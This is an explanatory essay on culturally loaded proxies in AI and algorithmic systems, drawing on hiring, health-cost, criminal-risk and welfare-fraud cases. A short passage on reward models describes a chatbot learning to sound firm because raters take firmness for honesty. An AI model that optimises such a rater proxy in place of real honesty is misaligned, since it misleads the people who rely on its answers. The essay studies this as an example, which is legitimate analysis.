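# Culturally Loaded Proxies in AI Objectives and the Values They Carry

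## What a proxy is and when it is culturally loaded

A proxy is an observable variable that people use in place of something they want to know or promote but cannot observe. Developers cannot record honesty, medical need or helpfulness directly, so they train AI systems on things they can record, such as spending, arrests, test answers or clicks. A proxy often works only where people live or behave in a certain way. It is *culturally loaded* when its relation to the thing it replaces varies between communities because their customs or institutions differ. A system that relies on such a proxy measures everyone by one community's habits, usually though nobody decided that it should.

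Job interviews provide a simple example. In January 2021, Brendan Baker of Massachusetts applied for a supply-chain job at the pharmacy chain CVS and took a recorded video interview on HireVue's software. He did not get the job. His *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the software used applicants' voice intonation, eye contact and apparent enthusiasm, and until recently their facial expressions, to give employers a numerical "employability" score. Some of the possible questions concerned integrity, and Baker's lawyers argued that the interview amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts bars employers from giving. A federal judge let a claim about missing legal notices go forward, according to New England Biz Law Update (2024), and HR Dive reported a tentative settlement in July 2024.

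The complaint does not give HireVue's formula, so a cruder, imaginary system is a better example for explaining the terms. In this system, a camera records whether a candidate holds the interviewer's gaze, and a program counts a steady gaze as a sign of honesty.

### Where a proxy can sit

Honesty is the *construct* here, what the employer wants to know but cannot observe. Gaze is a *feature*, an input the model uses to make its prediction. To learn how much weight to give gaze, the model needs past cases that each come with an answer, called a *label*. Firms have no record of their applicants' true honesty, so the employer would probably use recruiters' old verdicts as labels, or a record of which employees later lost their jobs for misconduct. The *objective* is the quantity the model is trained to predict accurately or to maximise, in this case agreement with the labels.

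So even this crude system contains two proxies for honesty, gaze and the recruiters' verdicts, and they go wrong in different ways. If the verdicts used as labels are sound and the training data cover everybody, the model can learn that gaze is uninformative and give it no weight. The model can't correct for bad labels in the same way. If the recruiters simply trusted people who looked at them, a model that reproduces their verdicts perfectly will appear perfectly accurate, because its error rate is measured against those same verdicts.

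A proxy can also be part of the *reward*. Chatbot developers often ask people, called *raters*, to pick the better of two answers. They use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers, and then train the chatbot to get high scores. If raters mistake a firm tone for an honest one, the chatbot learns to sound firm. It then produces this doubtful sign of honesty itself, whereas the interview program only judges people by it.

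### Measurement invariance

Psychologists and educational testers have worried for a long time about what their recorded variables measure, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, carried their vocabulary over to computing. The piece of it that matters most for cultural loading is *measurement invariance*. Write T for the construct, X for the measure and G for the group a person belongs to. The measure is invariant if

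P(X | T, G) = P(X | T).

Once we know how honest a candidate is, knowing which community they come from does not help us predict the score any better. *Scale length does matter* (D'Urso, De Roover and colleagues, 2021) describes this condition as a score that depends only on the underlying construct and not on group membership.

Suppose that among equally honest candidates, 80% in community A hold the interviewer's gaze and 40% in community B do. The left side of the equation changes with G, so the measure is not invariant. Suppose also that each community has 1,000 candidates, 900 of them honest, and that dishonest candidates hold the gaze half as often as honest ones (40% in A, 20% in B). The program passes 760 people from A and 380 from B. It rejects 180 honest candidates from A and 540 from B, three times as many, although the two communities are equally honest. Of the people who look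 away, 75% are honest in A and 87% in B, so a lowered gaze is weaker evidence of dishonesty in B. A program built in A will apply the 75% figure to both communities.

A measure can fail in this way through a shift or through a loss of signal. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the score on a test item as

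X = α + λξ + ε,

where ξ is the hidden trait, α a baseline, λ the strength with which the answer tracks the trait, and ε noise. (Psychologists call λ the "factor loading", which unluckily has nothing to do with cultural loading.) If everyone in B looks down more, honest or not, α is lower there, and a correction for the baseline might rescue the measure. If gaze in B depends on the interviewer's age or rank instead of on the candidate's honesty, λ is near zero and there is nothing to rescue. Sühr and colleagues add a possibility that no correction can deal with, which is that the construct itself differs between the groups.

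Several kinds of error, including random noise, can be mistaken for cultural loading. A camera that loses track of one candidate in ten, regardless of who they are, will cause some people to be misjudged but still satisfy the equation. Losing track of dark eyes more often than light ones does violate the equation, but custom doesn't cause that failure, so it isn't cultural loading as defined here.

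A true difference in the construct is easier to confuse with loading. Let gaze follow honesty in the same way in both communities, at 80% for the honest and 40% for the dishonest, but let 90% of candidates be honest in one and 70% in the other. Then 76% of the first group and 68% of the second hold the gaze. The program passes fewer people from the second community, and the measure is invariant all the same. A plain correlation between gaze and community therefore settles nothing, because a loaded measure and a faithful measure of a real difference both produce one. What separates them, as *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* explains, is the route: under invariance, group membership can affect the measure only by way of the construct. (A measure may also act as a stand-in for the group itself, which is a separate problem.)

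### What gaze tells in practice

The percentages above are invented, and the research on real gaze is messier and less favorable to the camera. Researchers in 58 countries asked people how they can tell when someone is lying, and 64% mentioned averted gaze, which was the most common answer in 51 of those countries (Vrij and Fisher, 2020, *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*). The belief appears to be wrong. A meta-analysis found that liars and truth tellers gaze in much the same way, and observers who can see a speaker but not hear one tell truth from lies 52% of the time, which is about chance. However, *Nonverbal cues to deception*, a 2024 study of Chinese participants, counts 117 of the 120 studies in that meta-analysis as Western.

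Customs of eye contact do seem to vary. In *Attention to Eye Contact in the West and East*, Akechi, Senju and colleagues (2013) cite a survey in which British and Italian respondents gave more importance to the rule of looking the other person in the eye than respondents in Japan and Hong Kong did. They also cite work showing that Japanese people keep less eye contact than Canadians or Trinidadians while thinking of an answer to a question, as candidates do for most of a job interview. In their own experiment, 20 Finnish and 20 Japanese students sat in front of a live person behind a window that could switch from opaque to clear. A direct gaze slowed the heart in both groups, but the Japanese students rated the person looking at them as angrier and less approachable than the Finns did. Akechi and colleagues conclude that the difference lies in social norms and not in physiology, though 40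 students are a small sample for a claim about East and West.

Vrij and Winkel (1991), in *Cultural Patterns in Dutch and Surinam Nonverbal Behavior*, came nearer to the comparison the definition requires, because they instructed some participants in a simulated police interview to tell the truth and others to lie. Black participants looked at their interviewer less often than white participants did, and gaze was not among the four behaviours that distinguished liars from truth tellers. If that holds generally, the imaginary interview program is worse than the worked example suggested, because its score would carry some information about where a candidate grew up and almost none about honesty.

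East Asians may not generally make less eye contact than Westerners. An abstract in *ECEM 2017* (2017), the proceedings of an eye-movement conference, describes 20 East Asian and 20 Western pairs who wore eye trackers while they introduced themselves and played story-telling games. The researchers expected less mutual gaze among the East Asian pairs but found no difference. A game between equals differs from an interview with a stranger who controls a job, so this study and one that finds gaze avoidance may both be right. But a designer who corrects for East Asian gaze avoidance based on a stereotype could introduce a bias where none existed.

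### The quarrel over test items

The idea of cultural loading comes from arguments about intelligence tests. Early in the twentieth century, Alfred Binet set out to identify French children who would need extra help at school. Michael Cole writes in *The Illusion of Culture-free Intelligence Testing* that Binet sampled the kinds of task that schools demanded, tried out many questions, and looked for those that about half the children of a given age could answer. Scores on these questions were a sensible proxy for readiness for a French school. Others began to treat the scores as a measure of general problem-solving ability, though Binet had warned against this.

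In *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon* (1980), a federal court in Illinois had to decide whether three such tests were biased against black children. Black children made up 62% of the pupils in Chicago's public schools and 82% of those in its classes for the "educable mentally handicapped". The two named plaintiffs had spent years in those classes before a re-evaluation found that they had normal intelligence and learning disabilities that teachers could remedy. Judge Grady distrusted the experts on both sides and went through the tests question by question.

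The most famous question asked what a child should do if a much smaller child starts a fight. The answer key gave full marks for walking away. Robert Williams, a psychologist who testified for the plaintiffs, said that black communities taught children to hit back. The school board cited a study that found the question about as hard for black children as for white children, relative to the rest of the test. Grady gave more weight to another study, in which black children failed the question about twice as often, and took this as strong reason to think the question was biased. By the definition above, he was looking at the wrong number. A loaded question would produce a doubled failure rate, but so would a real difference in the tested ability. Psychologists now check whether children of *equal* ability from different groups answer a question differently, and call such a difference *differential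 item functioning*.

Grady found nine suspect questions across the three tests, thought them too few to matter, and upheld the tests' use alongside other evidence. But in 1979 a federal judge in California had found the common IQ tests racially and culturally biased and barred the state's schools from using them to determine whether black pupils were mentally retarded, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Mother Dismayed as Race, IQ Test Collide*.

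Cole's own fieldwork among the Kpelle, rice farmers in Liberia, shows that the construct can vary between cultures as well as the measure. He asked a Kpelle acquaintance whether someone could be a clever farmer, and the acquaintance said no. A farmer could be hardworking or lucky, but "clever" described people who won arguments, knew how to deal with strangers or got others to help them. Replacing the biased questions in a French or American test would not make it measure cleverness in this sense.

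### Local facts and embedded values

"Honest people look you in the eye" is a factual claim that may be true in some places and false in others, and enough data could show where. "Confident people deserve the job" is a value judgement, which no amount of data can show to be false. A proxy carries an *embedded value* when it applies such a judgement without anyone having stated it. The distinction matters because measurement invariance concerns only the facts. An employer could have a measure of confidence that was perfectly accurate for every community, and using it to choose candidates would still favour people raised to show confidence.

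The Chicago test questions contain both kinds. In one, children had to say what they would do if they found a wallet in a shop, and the answer key gave credit for trying to return it. Williams objected that a black child who picked the wallet up could expect to be accused of theft. His objection was to the assumption that any customer could pick up a wallet without being accused, not to the value of returning lost property. In another, children had to explain why an established charity is usually a better recipient for a gift than someone begging in the street. This question has a value judgment built into it. The key gave no credit for answering that the beggar might keep the money, though Williams remarked that this is what one would want the beggar to do.

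Real interview software can mix the two. Baker's complaint alleges that HireVue often worked with the employer to define a "future top performer", and drew conclusions about an applicant's cultural fit. Defining a top performer is a value judgement made before the interview begins. Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) describes a complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union on behalf of an employee with a hearing disability who sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. After a HireVue interview, she allegedly received automated advice to "practice active listening". If the allegation is accurate, the advice rested on an assumption about how people show attention, and on the view that showing it is part of deserving promotion.

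### How a stand-in comes to look neutral

People argue about a proxy when it is new, but rarely after they have used it for twenty years. In *Proxies*, a history of reference objects and test materials, Mulvin (2021) argues that these "carry specific values, even as they disappear from view". He uses the word more broadly than this section has so far, to include the objects and images engineers use to calibrate their instruments, but the process he describes also applies to variables.

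Mulvin's best-known example is the photograph that the image-processing field knows as "Lena". In 1973 engineers at the University of Southern California needed something to scan, and they used the cropped centrefold of the November 1972 *Playboy*. The laboratory shared its test images with visitors, and by 1992 the first volume of a new journal on image processing contained more than 200 reproductions of the picture. In LSE's *Q&A with Dylan Mulvin on Proxies*, he attributes its rise to repetition and to a consensus that it was a good stand-in for the world. Many engineers defended it for its mix of textures and its wide range of light and dark. Even if they were right, those qualities don't explain why the picture was of a pale-skinned woman from a men's magazine. American colour television had its own test images, a set of 27 Kodak slides, and Mulvin links the narrowness of such materials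 to the poor reproduction of darker skin.

Upkeep adds to the effect. For over a century, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a particular piece of platinum-iridium. The metal picks up matter from its surroundings, so its keepers had written instructions for rubbing it with chamois leather, which few people who weighed things ever had reason to think about.

Sometimes a failure exposes the local assumption again. After American soldiers died in the Battle of Mogadishu, the US military concluded that its mock training cities looked too European. In *The Proxies That Shape Real Life, From Yodaville to the Golden Tagliatella*, Mulvin describes the replacement, an empty town in the Arizona desert meant to resemble crowded places across the developing world. A colonel later endorsed it as preparation for Iraq because both places were hot.

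## Training labels that stand in for what is wanted

Hospitals, insurers and courts also rely on labels that can make a model look accurate when it is copying a mistake, like the recruiters' verdicts in the imaginary hiring system. In one medical case, researchers obtained enough data to measure the harm.

### How an accurate model goes wrong

Let Y* be what the builder wants to know, such as how much care a patient will need next year. Nobody records need, so the builder records Y, the money spent on the patient, and looks for the model that predicts Y with the smallest error. Suppose spending depends both on need and on how easily people in the patient's group g get care:

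Y = a(g) × Y*

Access, a(g), equals 1 for a group that gets all the care it needs, and less for a group that doesn't.

Ruth and Dana are equally ill, and each needs $10,000 of care next year. Ruth has full access to care, so her bills come to $10,000. Dana lives two bus rides from the clinic and can't easily take time off work, so she gets only 70% of the care she needs (an access of 0.7) and her bills come to $7,000. A model that predicts spending perfectly scores them 10,000 and 7,000. If the hospital offers a nurse's help to everyone above 8,000, Ruth gets a nurse and Dana doesn't. A neighbour of Ruth's who also has full access but needs only $9,000 of care gets one too. In general, a cut-off of c on spending amounts to a cut-off of c/a(g) on need for a group g with access a(g). People with Dana's access must therefore need about $11,400 of care to qualify, compared with $8,000 for people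 with Ruth's.

The usual checks would miss this because the model makes no errors in either group, so more patient data or a better algorithm can't help. A less accurate model would produce a better outcome. If its only inputs were the two women's diagnoses, with no information about their access to care, it would predict roughly the average, $8,500, for both, and both would qualify.

This is *label bias*, a systematic difference between groups in how the recorded label relates to the construct. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, turn it into a test. Take R, the best possible prediction of the label for each group. The label is biased if, for two groups g and h,

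E[Y* | R, G = g] ≠ E[Y* | R, G = h].

People with the same score have different needs on average, depending on their group. At a score of 7,000, people with Ruth's access need $7,000 of care, and people with Dana's access need $10,000.

### An algorithm that predicted bills

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. A large academic hospital supplied the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, along with the patients' later health records, a combination outsiders rarely see.

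The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical spending in the following year. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at equal scores. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on who sees a doctor, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

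Their costs, however, were almost the same. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm worked as designed. The problem was that black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

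The study's best-known figures come from a simulation. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm automatically put forward. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill, which raised the black share to 46.5%. The increase measures how far the scores departed from need. No hospital could expect the same result from a better algorithm, because the swaps relied on illness recorded during the year the algorithm had to predict.

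A second experiment shows more realistically what a new label could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same data, again without race, and changed only the label. One label, avoidable costs, counted only the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share who were black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
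|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of black patients among those chosen. But the chosen patients accounted for a smaller share of total spending, which might matter to an insurer.

The hospital's doctors had the final say over enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients from each band of scores but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band, the figure would have been 26.9%.

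The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. It found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, with no change to the features or training process.

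### Care received and care needed

Using spending as a label for need means assuming that people receive the care they need. There were decent reasons to think this was harmless. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost summarises health needs efficiently and that many data sets include it in a form that needs no cleaning. Sicker people do cost more on average. The Society of Actuaries measured accuracy by how well algorithms predicted cost when it compared ten of the most widely used ones. Everyone in the hospital's data also had insurance, which removes the most obvious obstacle to care.

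Patients with insurance may still lack transport to the clinic or childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues point to such obstacles, which affect poorer patients more, and to relations between patients and doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned black patients to a black or a white doctor. Those who saw a black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care. Because assignment was random, differences in income or insurance can't easily explain the result. Spending is therefore a culturally loaded label as well as an imprecise one, because how much is spent on a given illness depends on local institutions and people's experience of them.

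Even for a hospital that wanted only to save money, avoidable cost would be a better label than total cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. If the hospital did mean to predict total spending, spending would hardly be a proxy, and the argument would be about values, namely whether an expensive patient should get help before a sicker one who costs less.

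Coots, Linn and colleagues describe similar worries about other medical scores in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2024). The Framingham Risk Score, an early tool for deciding who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs, predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure. Black Americans had higher rates of heart failure than other groups, so coronary disease was a poorer guide to their overall risk. Another model predicts how many years of life a patient would gain from lung cancer screening. Black people have a lower average life expectancy, partly because of income and where they live, so the model may partly measure those disadvantages instead of the value of a scan.

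### When more data makes a prediction worse

Developers often give a model every feature they have, expecting it to use the informative ones and ignore the rest. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the label is biased, adding features can make a model worse at predicting the true outcome. For example, a model given only Ruth's and Dana's diagnoses treats them alike. If the developer adds last year's bills, the model can pick up Dana's poor access to care, and it then predicts her spending better and her need worse.

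Arrests are a second example. American judges often decide whether to detain someone before trial partly on a statistical estimate of the danger they pose. The judges want to know whether the person will commit a crime, but the tools learn from later arrests and convictions, because nobody has a record of undetected crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle which found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Other researchers estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones, and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after accounting for how much people sped.

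An invented example shows how location can mislead a model trained to predict arrests. Northside and Southside have 1,000 residents each. In both places, half the residents have an 80% chance of offending in any year and half have a 20% chance. Police catch 75% of offenders in Northside and 25% in Southside. After a year, 625 people in Northside and 875 in Southside have no arrest. A clean record is stronger evidence of low risk in Northside, because police there have already caught most of the frequent offenders. Of the people with clean records, 39% in Northside and 47% in Southside will offend in the second year, but police will arrest 29% in Northside and only 12% in Southside. A model given only arrest records assigns all 1,500 the same score. Adding their neighbourhood makes its arrest predictions more accurate, but it then gives the Northside residents higher scores even though the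 Southside residents are more likely to offend.

To state the condition, let X be the features already in the model and Z the extra one, with Y* for offending and Y for arrest. Leaving Z out improves the prediction of Y* if

E[Cov(Y*, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] have opposite signs.

Omitting Z helps if, among people who look the same on the other features, Z goes up with the label and down with what the builder wants (Y*), or the reverse. It also helps if Z has no relation to Y* among those people. The proof covers squared error and a feature that enters the prediction linearly, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues saw the same pattern with other measures of accuracy.

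A developer can calculate the covariance with arrests from the data, but needs another source for the covariance with offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried several assumptions about it on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, using real rearrests and simulated reoffending. A model with only age and past arrests did better than one that also used location when they assumed that, of two people alike in age and past arrests, the one arrested in a heavily policed area was less likely to reoffend. The model with location did better when they assumed that this person was clearly more likely to reoffend. The results don't establish whether any real court should drop location, but they show that arrest data alone can't settle the question, however much of it the court has.

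The medical evidence is firmer, because hospitals do have records of later illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic copy of Obermeyer's data to train two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographics and past spending. At every programme size, the model with fewer features selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more black patients.

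Adding race as a feature can do harm. On the same synthetic data, a cost model without race gave equal scores to black and white patients who went on to have different costs. A developer might try to fix this by adding race. When Mhasawade and colleagues did so, the two groups' costs matched at the 55th percentile, but the gap in chronic illness widened. The change made the model fairer when judged by cost, which was the biased label, but less fair to sick patients.

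### Cost prediction since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the algorithm, but press reports collected by KFF Health News identified the seller as Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth. The day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to prove that the algorithm wasn't racially biased or stop using it, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* in Becker's Hospital Review.

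According to Coots and colleagues, predicting medical expenses is still a common way to choose patients for care management. Andriola, Ellis and colleagues (2024) write in *A Novel Machine Learning Algorithm for Creating Risk-Adjusted Payment Formulas* that people who manage and pay for health care widely use models of spending and similar outcomes despite "well-documented deficiencies".

Companies that sell such predictions defend the use of cost as a label. An article published by HIT Consultant (2026), a health technology outlet, argues that projected cost is a practical proxy for severity because it correlates strongly with complex illness, whereas the way doctors score and document illness varies widely between populations. On this view, every label is imperfect, but cost at least means the same thing everywhere. The point about documentation is a good one, and Coots and colleagues themselves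 warn that a model trained on diabetes diagnoses could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care.

But a patient with undiagnosed diabetes doesn't get bills for treating it either, so cost misses the same illness that diagnoses miss, as well as illness that people know they have but can't get treated. Even when spending is recorded consistently, equally ill patients may not have equal spending. The correlation offers little reassurance, because the predictions from Obermeyer's three labels were also highly correlated, yet they selected very different groups of patients.

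Label bias pushes whole groups up or down the ranking, whereas random noise in the labels makes a model less precise for everyone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if a label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, extra features will generally improve predictions of the truth as well as of the label.

To find out which kind of error a label has, researchers need a measure that doesn't also depend on access to care. Coots and colleagues, for instance, use a national survey that tests participants' blood for diabetes, whether or not a doctor has diagnosed them. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs at least one unbiased measure, and that it is unclear how to identify a biased label without one. This is a serious difficulty for predicting crime, because phone data can show who was speeding but not who committed a burglary.

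California has moved furthest from relying on cost. A state law reproduced by FindLaw requires risk algorithms in Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to reduce racial and other biases. They must do this by comparing patients' burden of disease with the care they have used, and by considering risk factors beyond cost. The state's Department of Health Care Services has built its own algorithm, and the department's *About RSST* says that Medi-Cal's managed care plans must use the algorithm's risk tiers from January 1, 2027.

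DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes separate models for adults and children that predict harmful health events, social risk and underuse of care. Signs of underuse include an emergency visit without a primary care follow-up, or a psychiatric diagnosis without a recent prescription refill. A model that predicts cost could easily misclassify these patients as healthy. The state aimed to limit the high-risk tier to about 10% of members. In a test on past data, that tier contained 23% of the adults who had one of the predicted outcomes within a year.

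That result again comes from testing the models against their own labels, which are drawn entirely from insurance claims and eligibility records. Counting missed care as a sign of need also adds assumptions about which care people should have. In the children's models, the label for underuse includes some preventive services that only girls receive, and DHCS attributes the models' slightly worse performance for boys to that choice.

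## Input features that assume one way of living

Agencies that pay benefits or police immigration can't investigate everybody, so several in Europe have used software to choose whom to check. The software flags some patterns in records of where people live, what they study or whom they want to marry as suspicious, and it rarely has direct evidence of fraud. Whether a pattern deserves suspicion depends on how people in a given community ordinarily live.

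### Danish households that stand out

In Denmark, single pensioners and single parents can get extra benefits. Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays them, looks for people who falsely claim to be single, partly with a model called "Really Single". Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) draws on redacted documents about this model and three others, out of as many as 60 algorithms the authority had in 2019.

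Really Single repeatedly splits claimants into smaller groups by feature, and treats those who end up alone after only a few splits as anomalies. The known features include income, marital status, how long someone has lived in the area, and a housing score based on the home's size and number of rooms. Because the system doesn't learn from past fraud cases, the idea that an unusual household is suspicious comes entirely from its designers. Officials told Amnesty that an address with "far too many residents" for its size would count as a sign of fraud, and gave the example of 20 adults in a two-room flat.

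Twenty adults in two rooms would look odd almost anywhere, but whether it looks odd for grandparents to live with their grandchildren depends on the community. A 2022 study cited by Amnesty found that 3% of elderly people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 14% of elderly Arabs, 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. A rule that flagged only extended families would flag elderly people from Pakistan almost 14 times as often as those from the Danish majority.

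The real model combines several features, and it may also flag a widow who lives alone in a large house, so its actual disparity could be much smaller. Nobody outside the authority can measure that disparity. When Amnesty asked for results by demographic group, the authority replied that it didn't hold the demographic data and that it continually overwrote its list of high-risk cases.

According to the documents, the model uses income to find people who earn so little that they probably couldn't manage alone. This assumes that a hidden partner is the only likely source of help, but some people get help from their parents or a brother.

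Another model, "Model Abroad", flags people who may have left Denmark without telling the authority. It scores their ties to other countries using data such as border crossings, property, bank accounts and citizenship, and the authority focuses on people with medium or strong ties outside the European Economic Area. An official argued that foreign citizens have more reason to leave when they retire because they have family to go home to. But an immigrant can own a flat in Ankara and visit it every summer while living in Aarhus. The authority replied that ties to Denmark outweigh ties abroad, and that citizenship alone never produces more than a weak tie. If so, the model will wrongly flag fewer immigrants than its list of features suggests.

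Amnesty asked Denmark to pause the system. Udbetaling Danmark denied that its models had discrimination built into them, and pointed out that a caseworker reviews every case before the authority acts. In an account of its controls, it defended them as a cost-effective and uniform way to protect the 260 billion kroner it pays out each year. The employment minister sent this account to parliament in December 2024. Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Orientering om redegørelse fra Udbetaling Danmarks bestyrelse* (2024), the letter sent with it, notes the authority's assurance that it doesn't use data on people's precise location.

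Outsiders have still found it hard to check such assurances. When a journalist asked for the authority's impact assessment of some of its controls, the authority left out certain information because it was wrong. Folketingets Ombudsmand, the parliamentary ombudsman, concluded in *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (2025) that public bodies can't generally withhold information for that reason. The government also wants more AI in casework. Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) describes a draft law from September 2026 that would make it easier for public bodies to use AI on citizens' data, and critics who think it is too vague about how humans would keep control.

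### Dutch students who live near their parents

Dutch students who live away from their parents get about €200 a month more in grants than those who live at home, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The student-finance agency, DUO, sent inspectors to the homes of students it suspected of pretending to have moved out. From 2012 to 2023 it scored students with a simple set of rules based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home (*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025). Students scored higher if they were young, attended a vocational college or lived close to their parents.

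The rules drew on the "experience" of DUO's investigators and treated living near one's parents as a sign of risk, because a student who registers at a friend's address three streets away may well still live at home. This assumes that students who really leave home go some distance. A student whose parents already live in a college town has less reason to, and may rent a room nearby or move in with relatives. DutchNews.nl reports that living with a brother or aunt also counted as a sign of risk, though such students had a legal right to the larger grant.

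The first evidence of a disparity came from journalists who spoke to 32 lawyers. These lawyers had handled the cases of 376 accused students, 97% of whom had ethnic minority roots, according to DutchNews.nl (2023). This figure couldn't show how often DUO checked each group, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from those who just pay. When the research group Algorithm Audit first examined the profile, it declined to say whether DUO had discriminated indirectly until it had data on students' backgrounds, according to a parliamentary annex published by Officiële bekendmakingen.

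Statistics Netherlands then supplied aggregate figures on the migration background of more than 300,000 students. Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB* used these figures to show that the profile was biased against students with a non-European migration background, and traced the bias to two features, vocational education and distance. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) explains that students with a migration background usually live closer to their parents.

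Besides using the formula, DUO's staff chose students by hand, and Algorithm Audit found that this made the bias worse. Even among students with low risk scores, inspectors visited those of non-European descent more often than others, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Removing distance from the formula would therefore have left some of the bias.

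In March 2024 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised for indirect discrimination. In EU law, this means that a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. That November the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated the EU's data protection law, as DataGuidance reported. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO had given some students higher risk scores without properly justifying its criteria, and had never evaluated how well the algorithm worked.

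### Rotterdam's language feature

Rotterdam's system used machine learning, so its weights came from data instead of investigators' rules. The city pays welfare to about 30,000 people a year. In 2017 it began scoring them with a model built by the consulting firm Accenture, according to a WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The model learned from people the city had investigated, and its features included age, gender and ability in Dutch. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* adds mental health history and relationships to the list. Lighthouse's journalists spent two years trying to get the model, its code and its training data.

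Language ability might predict wrong payments, because a person who reads Dutch badly is more likely to misunderstand a question on a Dutch form. If the city counts any wrong payment as a hit, the feature will help to find hits. But the feature then measures how hard the forms are for immigrants, while the model's output is labelled as a risk of cheating. It also lowers the risk score of fluent Dutch speakers who lie on the form.

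Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that some of the data could produce biased results and that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. It then tried to build a better model. *Reexamining benefit recipients*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, explains that it gave up because it couldn't rule out that features such as language skills were related to nationality or origin.

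### Couples with an age gap

Since April 2019, the UK Home Office has used a model trained on about three years of earlier referrals to look for sham marriages, which people enter to get around immigration rules, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021). The model uses eight risk factors to rate each couple green or red, where red is a recommendation to investigate. In one 12-month period, the Home Office received 16,600 notices of marriages involving a non-European national and investigated 1,299 of them, or about 8%, according to *The Home Office Laboratory*.

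The Home Office has disclosed only some of the factors, including the age difference between the partners, the number of trips they have taken together, and whether the registrar noticed anything unusual in how they behaved. These factors reflect an expectation that couples will be close in age, go on holiday together, and act affectionately in front of an official.

Public Law Project, a legal charity, went to the First-tier Tribunal to get the rest of the list. Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist, gave evidence on how an age gap between partners could mislead the model. Suppose large gaps often accompany sham marriages in most of the population, but in some minority they are the norm and tend to indicate real marriages. A model trained for the best overall accuracy will learn the majority's pattern and be systematically less accurate for the minority. Developers could fix this by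 fitting a separate model for the minority, but they would need to use nationality, which the Home Office maintains isn't an input.

According to Home Office figures, the model gave a red rating to between 20% and 25% of couples that included a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian, compared with about 15% for Pakistanis and 10% for Indians. These figures don't show that the age gap caused the differences. Other factors could explain them, including real differences in how often people of each nationality enter sham marriages. The age gap is a plausible example of cultural loading, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on distance in the Dutch case.

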